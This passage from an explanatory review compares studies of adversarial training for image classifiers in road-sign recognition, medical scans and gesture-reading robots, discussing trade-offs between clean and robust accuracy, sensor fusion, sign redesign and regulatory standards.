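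When Zhang and colleagues trained this defence on artificial raw images made from finished photographs instead of real sensor data, its accuracy under PGD at 4/255 fell from 66.17% to 47.29%. A camera simulator that leaves out a real sensor's noise and lens errors may therefore be a poor basis for training.

A method closer to mixed training would create adversarial examples in the raw data, pass them and the clean examples through a simulated camera, and train the classifier on both. Phan and colleagues' imitation networks supply the gradients this requires, but were used to attack classifiers, not to train them. *RAW-Adapter* (2025) provides test images with natural damage simulated at the raw stage, including poor lighting, bad weather, blur and sensor faults. It covers object detection and segmentation, which labels each pixel, and doesn't include attacks.

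### Adding a second sensor

A second sensor, such as a lidar, which measures distances with laser light, helps most when an attack on one sensor has no effect on the other. If one attack fools the camera 50% of the time and another independently fools the lidar 10% of the time, both are fooled in 5% of cases. When only one is fooled, the system must still notice the disagreement and respond safely. Lidar and radar are better at confirming that an object exists than at reading a speed limit, so a stored map may be a more useful check for signs.

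The calculation is wrong if one object can fool both sensors. If 80% of the objects that fool the camera also fool the lidar, both fail in 40% of cases, not 5%. Kühr and colleagues cite work on 3D objects that could fool cameras and lidar at once, and on physical attacks that work against several cameras.

Many cars may not have this protection for signs. Wang and colleagues found 13 leading brands in the United States that offer camera-based sign recognition. For 12 of them, the websites and manuals mentioned no source of information other than the camera.

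### What accuracy on edited pixels predicts

A classifier that withstands every change of up to 8/255 to its final input also withstands any physical change that alters that input by no more than 8/255. A test with a strong attack estimates how often the classifier withstands such changes, provided the test images come from the deployed camera and its processor. The test does not show whether the classifier withstands larger changes or other kinds of change.

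In *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (2025), a network trained against pixel-limit attacks had 58.39% accuracy under those attacks, 67.82% under colour changes and 43.49% under small shape distortions. It classified only 13.2% of images correctly under every one of the 12 attacks tested. Cameras and viewing angles alter colour and shape, so the 58.39% figure alone could overstate or understate the network's robustness in use.

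The same robust accuracy can then lead to very different outcomes, depending on the rest of the system. Suppose a classifier is right 40% of the time under attack, and a car with memory has five independent chances to read a sign. The car detects a real sign at least once in 92% of approaches, but rejects a fake sign all five times in only 1%.

The same arithmetic applies to errors on clean images. If a classifier detects a nonexistent stop sign at 1% of opportunities, such a car would store a false detection in about 5% of approaches, even without an attacker. A training mixture that even slightly raises the false detection rate could therefore cause more unnecessary braking than its clean accuracy on single images suggests.

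## What have studies of road signs, medical images and robots found?

In all three fields, training on altered images usually made networks more resistant to the same kind of alteration. The loss of accuracy on clean images ranged from undetectable on chest X-rays to more than 26 percentage points for a robot that reads hand gestures. Small datasets, incomplete retraining and small tests explain part of that range.

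### Stickered signs and a model car

Bi, Shi and Qu (2025), in *Enhancing Autonomous Driving*, varied the share of altered training images for a model car with a single camera. The car responds to eight sign designs, two each for "forward", "left", "right" and "stop". The attack put printed QR codes, coloured bars and graffiti on the signs, in five arrangements. ResNet-18, trained only on photographs of normal signs, recognised every normal sign in the test. Its accuracy was 89% with graffiti alone, 75% with coloured bars, 50% with QR codes and 38% with the combined stickers.

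They then replaced part of the training set with photographs of stickered signs, keeping the total at 4,800. The table's last column is for their own network, a deeper version of ResNet-18 with added layers that give more weight to informative channels and image regions.

| Share of stickered images | Normal images | ResNet-18, stickered signs | AlexNet, stickered signs | CBAM-ResNet26, stickered signs |
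|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4,800 | 38% | 30% | 63% |
| 17% | 4,000 | 45% | 37% | 71% |
| 25% | 3,600 | 68% | 55% | 84% |
| 33% | 3,200 | 75% | 63% | 89% |
| 50% | 2,400 | 77% | 64% | 88% |

Nearly all the improvement came by the time a third of the images showed stickers. The figures for each action are consistent with 40 trials, or 160 in all, so ResNet-18's 75% and 77% probably mean 120 and 123 correct answers, a difference that could easily be chance.

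Accuracy on normal signs fell sharply as the share of adversarial training images rose from 33% to 50%, but the paper is inconsistent about which network this describes. In the text, ResNet-18's accuracy falls from close to 100% to 78%, while the corresponding table lists a fall from 95% to 78% for CBAM-ResNet26. The table also shows that the car's recognition rate fell from 92% to 65% for "left" signs and from 97% to 85% for stop signs.

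Bi and colleagues recommend one stickered image for every two normal ones, a share of 33%. Raising the share to 50% made CBAM-ResNet26 slightly less accurate on stickered signs and much less accurate on normal ones. If the normal-sign figures belong to ResNet-18 instead, the 50% share is better only when more than about 90% of signs have stickers. Bi and colleagues don't report normal-sign accuracy for shares of 17% and 25%, so the experiment can't show that 33% is better than a somewhat smaller share.

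The cause of the fall is also unclear, because the number of normal images dropped by a quarter over the same step. Training a network on 2,400 normal images alone would have separated the two effects. Rectangle training lowered clean accuracy by at most 6.2 points in Wu and colleagues' road-sign test, so a loss of 17 points or more is not typical of sticker training.

The test conditions were also much easier than those on a road. The researchers blocked outside light, kept the lamps constant and placed the car 10 to 30 centimetres from each sign. The car acted only when one action had a probability above 0.5. Otherwise, it swung left and right and drove past. Some failures may therefore reflect low confidence rather than a misread sign.

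The researchers chose the stickers by hand rather than using an algorithm to optimise them against the retrained networks. They also fixed the stickered photographs in advance, which makes this closer to ordinary data augmentation than to adversarial training. The 75% accuracy was measured on signs with familiar clutter, so it doesn't predict how the car would cope with stickers designed by an attacker who had studied the new network.

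### Choosing a fair baseline for road signs

How much robust training seems to reduce clean accuracy depends on the ordinary network that researchers compare it with. In *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on Traffic Sign Classifiers beyond Standard Baselines*, Pavlitska, Müller and Zöllner (2024) trained eight networks without any defence on the 43-class German benchmark. Clean accuracy ranged from 96.06% for ShuffleNetV2 to 99.43% for CNN-STN, a small network with a component that straightens and centres the sign. On a test set of about 12,600 images, that is a range of roughly 500 errors down to 70. A robust classifier with 97% clean accuracy would make fewer errors than ShuffleNetV2 but about five times as many as CNN-STN.

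The choice of baseline also affects how dangerous an attack looks. Pavlitska and colleagues printed altered stop signs, pinned them to a white wall and moved a camera towards them. The table shows how often three networks classified the sign as the attacker's chosen wrong class. The subtle attack resembles dirt or graffiti, and the visible one is less restricted in appearance.

| Network | American signs, subtle | American signs, visible | German signs, subtle | German signs, visible |
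|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small standard network | 100% | 100% | 1.7% | 39.1% |
| Large standard network | 52.0% | 61.0% | 2.7% | 4.6% |
| CNN-STN | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The same small design was completely vulnerable after training on American signs and almost immune to the subtle attack after training on German ones. Researchers have often tested new attacks on this network and its larger counterpart, so a defence tested only on the small network could look more useful than it would be elsewhere. Digital and printed attacks also had different effects on CNN-STN. On American signs, the visible digital attack gave it 99.99% confidence in the wrong class, but the printed version never succeeded. Even when an attack of this kind failed, the network might have chosen a different wrong class.

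### Redesigning the signs

Road authorities can change the signs as well as the classifier. Shua, David and Sharif (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Through Artifact Design*, treat the design of the signs as something to optimise together with the network's weights:

$$\min_{S,\,\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\max_{\delta} L(\theta, x_S + \delta, y)\right].$$

Here $S$ is the set of sign designs and $x_S$ is an image of a sign made to that design. The other symbols have the same meaning as in ordinary adversarial training. The outer shape of each sign stays fixed because drivers rely on it, and the method changes only the symbol inside and its colour:

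1. For one class at a time, try five alternative symbols, such as different drawings of a bicycle. Train networks adversarially on each version and keep the most robust.
2. Give every symbol a starting colour, and train the network on part of the data.
3. Attack images of one class, compute how the loss depends on that symbol's colour, and move the colour slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.
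4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for the next class, for several hundred rounds.

The test covered seven classes, including "no overtaking", "slippery road" and "children". Shua and colleagues placed the symbols on photographs of signs from Austrian motorways, then added blur, noise, darkness and other effects by computer. In each pair of rows below, both models were trained adversarially. The pixel attack is AutoAttack at 8/255. The sticker attack places four squares, covering about 5% of the image, where they do the most harm.

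| Attack and network | Sign design | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel changes, ResNet-18 | Original | 87.84% | 49.25% |
| Pixel changes, ResNet-18 | Optimised | 93.47% | 74.43% |
| Pixel changes, MobileNet | Original | 77.29% | 28.09% |
| Pixel changes, MobileNet | Optimised | 89.33% | 60.58% |
| Stickers, ResNet-18 | Original | 95.81% | 67.53% |
| Stickers, ResNet-18 | Optimised | 97.11% | 83.86% |

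Redesign improved both accuracies, so there is no break-even rate to calculate. This fits the artificial problem of Tsipras and colleagues, in which a more reliable strong feature would reduce the loss. Most of the gain came from colour. If each symbol has its own colour, an attacker has to disguise a large and consistent difference instead of the fine outline of a truck or a bicycle. Random colours, or a different bright colour for each class, worked less well than the optimised set.

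The gain also seems to come from the sign designs rather than from chance in one training run. When the researchers trained new networks from scratch on the optimised designs, robust accuracy under the pixel attack stayed within about 3 points of the original result. With a different adversarial training method, redesigning the signs raised robust accuracy from 52.67% to 69.26% and clean accuracy from 89.80% to 92.59%.

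People found one set of new signs harder to read. In an online test with 108 participants, average accuracy was 94% on the original signs, 93% on those optimised against stickers and 90% on those optimised against pixel changes. Only the drop to 90% was statistically significant, and it raised the error rate from 6% to 10%. The participants had just seen a key to the signs and weren't driving. The difference might disappear with practice or widen at speed and in poor light.

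All the attacks were digital, and nobody made or photographed a redesigned sign. Paint fades and street lamps change how colours look, which could weaken a defence that depends mainly on colour. A country would also have old and new signs side by side for years, so a classifier would have to recognise both.

### X-rays and other scans

Hospitals store scans as files, so an attacker with access to the files can change exact pixel values. In *Advancing diagnostic performance and clinical usability of neural networks via adversarial training*, Han, Nebelung and colleagues (2021) mention insurance fraud and manipulated drug trials as possible motives. They trained ResNet-50 on 191,027 chest X-rays, 3,081 slices from knee scans and 6,691 lung-cancer patches from CT scans. The training attack was 10-step PGD with a limit of 0.005, or about 1.3 brightness steps.

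They measured performance by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the chance that the network scores a randomly chosen image with the disease higher than one without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. Standard adversarial training clearly lowered the AUC on the knee and lung images, and lowered it less on the much larger X-ray collection. With dual normalisation, which gives clean and adversarial images separate normalisation layers, they found no significant difference from ordinary training on any of the three datasets.

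Han and colleagues conclude that large datasets and dual normalisation together remove the loss of accuracy, but their tests could easily have missed a real but modest loss. The main X-ray test had only 202 images, and the researchers called a difference significant only if its p-value was below 0.001, a much stricter threshold than the usual 0.05. Pneumonia was an exception, as the adversarially trained networks classified it less accurately and less consistently. It appears in only 2.4% of the X-ray collection, and at that rate 202 images would include about five cases.

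A second test used 22,433 X-rays from another institution. The dual network again performed nearly as well as the ordinary one, but was slightly worse at detecting an enlarged heart, fluid in the lungs and collapsed lung tissue. This test is more informative because it is larger and because hospitals use different equipment.

The equal accuracy also comes from the network's clean branch and the protection from its adversarial branch, so a hospital that wanted both would need to know which scans somebody had altered.

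In the study, six radiologists rated saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect the network's loss, on a scale from 0 (unrelated to the disease) to 5 (pointing clearly to it). Each radiologist rated 100 images of each kind. They didn't diagnose patients with the network's help.

| Image type | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Adversarial with dual normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
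| Chest X-ray | 0.57 | 2.20 | 2.69 |
| Knee MRI | 0.49 | 0.74 | 2.17 |
| Lung CT | 0.47 | 2.32 | 2.50 |

Adversarial training made the maps much more meaningful, and random noise could not fully replace it. In a smaller comparison, one radiologist's scores averaged 2.14 for maps from an adversarially trained network and 1.14 or 1.35, depending on the strength of the noise, for maps from networks trained with noise. The best average in the table is still below 3, the score for a "definite partial correlation". Han and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows whether such maps help doctors make better diagnoses.

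### Tissue slides

Three members of that team later worked on a study that found no extra protection from dual normalisation. In *Adversarial attacks and adversarial robustness in computational pathology* (2022), Ghaffari Laleh, Truhn and colleagues trained networks on microscope slides from 897 patients to distinguish three types of kidney cancer, then tested them on slides from 249 patients at another hospital. They used PGD at three very small limits. The table gives the AUC.

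| Network and training | Clean | Limit 0.00025 | Limit 0.00075 | Limit 0.0015 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet, ordinary | 0.960 | 0.919 | 0.749 | 0.429 |
| ResNet, adversarial | 0.954 | 0.951 | 0.944 | 0.932 |
| Vision transformer, ordinary | 0.958 | 0.944 | 0.908 | 0.827 |
| Vision transformer, adversarial | 0.938 | 0.932 | 0.922 | 0.906 |

A ResNet with dual normalisation had a clean AUC of 0.946 and was no more robust than the one with ordinary adversarial training. On the harder task of telling apart two types of stomach cancer, adversarial training lowered the ResNet's clean AUC from 0.782 to 0.754. At the largest attack limit, it raised the AUC from 0.000 to 0.595. An AUC of 0.000 means that the attack had completely reversed the network's ranking.

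The adversarially trained ResNet in the table had a higher AUC than either transformer at every attack strength, and its clean AUC was only 0.004 below that of the ordinary transformer. Among the networks without any special training, the transformer resisted attacks better, which is why Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues recommend vision transformers. In a separate test on 450 image tiles, AutoAttack at the largest limit succeeded on 3.8% of tiles with the adversarially trained transformer and 6.9% with the adversarially trained ResNet.

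The transformer's natural robustness may also depend on how small the changes were. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a limit of 0.0015 is less than half a brightness step in an 8-bit image, so saving the altered slide in that format would remove the change by rounding. The attacker would have to alter the values after the software had opened the file. Under attack at 4/255, about ten times that limit, Rebuffi and colleagues' ordinary transformer classified no ImageNet photographs correctly.

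### A robot that reads gestures

In *Adversarial Training is Not Ready for Robot Learning*, Lechner, Hasani and colleagues (2021) asked whether a network's loss of accuracy on a test set makes a robot behave worse in a room. Their wheeled robot follows a person at about a metre. One network detects gestures that switch the robot on or off, and another steers it using lidar data.

The researchers adapted the gesture network, a ResNet-50, with 1,825 images in three classes and one-step adversarial examples. They then tested each version in seven situations, such as direct sunlight or an operator wearing a surgical mask, and counted the misread gestures that wrongly switched the robot on or off.

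| Training limit | Clean accuracy | Accuracy on adversarial training images | Harmful misreadings |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.4% | Not applicable | 2 |
| 1/255 | 92.8% | 52.0% | 2 |
| 2/255 | 71.9% | 32.5% | 18 |

At a limit of 2/255, the robot became much less reliable, although no person could see changes that small. The third column suggests that the network hadn't learned to resist the attack even on images it had trained on, since random guessing among three classes would be right about 33% of the time. The researchers adjusted only the last few layers to avoid overfitting, which left most of the filters from ordinary training unchanged. Xie and Yuille also failed to make an ordinary network robust by retuning only a small part of it. The robot experiment therefore shows that adjusting only the last few layers greatly reduces reliability and adds little robustness, but it is weaker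 evidence about adversarial training of a whole network.

The steering network used a mixed objective with a different kind of worst case:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L(f(x_i), y_i) + \lambda\,\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\max_{x \in D_j} L(f(x), z_j).$$

The first part is the ordinary loss. In the second, each $D_j$ is a set of lidar readings that show an obstacle directly ahead, $z_j$ stands for any response except driving forward, and $\lambda$ is the weight of this part. The training method computes an upper bound on the worst loss in each set, so unlike PGD, it can guarantee that the finished network never drives forward in those cases.

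With ordinary training, the robot completed all seven test courses, but an attack could make it drive towards a large object 10 centimetres away. The guaranteed versions were immune to this attack, but completed five, four and none of the courses as the rule became stricter. The last step only raised the limit on the other lidar rays' readings from 3 to 4 metres, yet accuracy fell from 73.4% to 53.2%. Most of the failures occurred while the robot was moving forward, in situations similar to those the rule covers.

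### Larger networks and simulated driving

The following year, Lechner, Amini and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness-Accuracy Tradeoff in Robot Learning*, tested whether newer methods would change the conclusion. They trained 456 networks, including larger ones and vision transformers. They trained some with adversarial weight perturbation, which also shifts the network's weights in a harmful direction during training so that it learns to tolerate such shifts.

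In the driving task, a network estimated the curve of the road from a camera image and steered a simulated car. Each version drove 100 times in each of four conditions: summer and winter, which were in the training images, and autumn and night, which were not. Most normally trained networks completed all 200 summer and winter runs without leaving the road. None of the networks trained with the larger perturbation limits could drive safely, and adversarial training also caused many more crashes in the new conditions, especially autumn. The larger convolutional network and the transformer performed best under strong adversarial training. The runs included no adversarial attacks, so they show how adversarial training affected normal driving but not whether it protected against attacks.

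The researchers measured both accuracy and robustness on the gesture task. This time they trained every layer, and they collected 459 new images to test clean accuracy. The attack took several gradient steps with a perturbation limit of 8/255.

| Network and training limit | Clean accuracy, new images | Accuracy under attack, validation images |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary | 93.5% | 2.3% |
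| ResNet-50, 1/255 | 86.1% | 18.9% |
| ResNet-50, 4/255 | 68.6% | 77.0% |
| ViT-Small, ordinary | 94.1% | 0.8% |
| ViT-Large, ordinary | 85.9% | 20.8% |
| ViT-Large, 2/255 | 89.6% | 67.1% |
| ViT-Large, 8/255 with weight perturbation | 88.9% | 89.7% |

Lechner and colleagues conclude that the loss of clean accuracy still outweighs the improvements from newer methods by an order of magnitude. The gesture results in the last row don't support so strong a conclusion. Compared with ViT-Small, the most accurate ordinary network, the robust ViT-Large was 5.2 points less accurate on clean images and about 89 points more accurate under attack, so the break-even attack rate is about 5.5%. The robust ViT-Large was also at least as accurate on clean images as the ordinary ViT-Large.

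That break-even rate is probably too low, because the two accuracies come from different images. The validation images resemble the training set, while the new ones imitate real use, which is how ResNet-50 could appear more accurate under attack than without one. If ViT-Large's robust accuracy on the new images were only 45%, the break-even rate would be about 11%, and a stronger attack might raise that rate further. ViT-Large also has 304 million weights, about 14 times as many as ViT-Small, which may be too many for a small robot's computer.

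### What standards and law require

Neither Article 15 of the EU AI Act nor ISO/PAS 8800 sets a minimum robust accuracy. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and lists adversarial examples among the threats that security measures must address where appropriate. Providers must state their system's accuracy in its instructions, but the article doesn't specify an attack or perturbation limit for testing. It also doesn't apply directly to cars that fall under the EU's separate vehicle-approval rules. ISO/PAS 8800, a 2024 specification on AI safety in road vehicles, provides a framework for deriving safety requirements and collecting evidence that a system meets them. The manufacturer therefore has to choose the attack, perturbation limit and acceptable error rate, and justify them for the vehicle.
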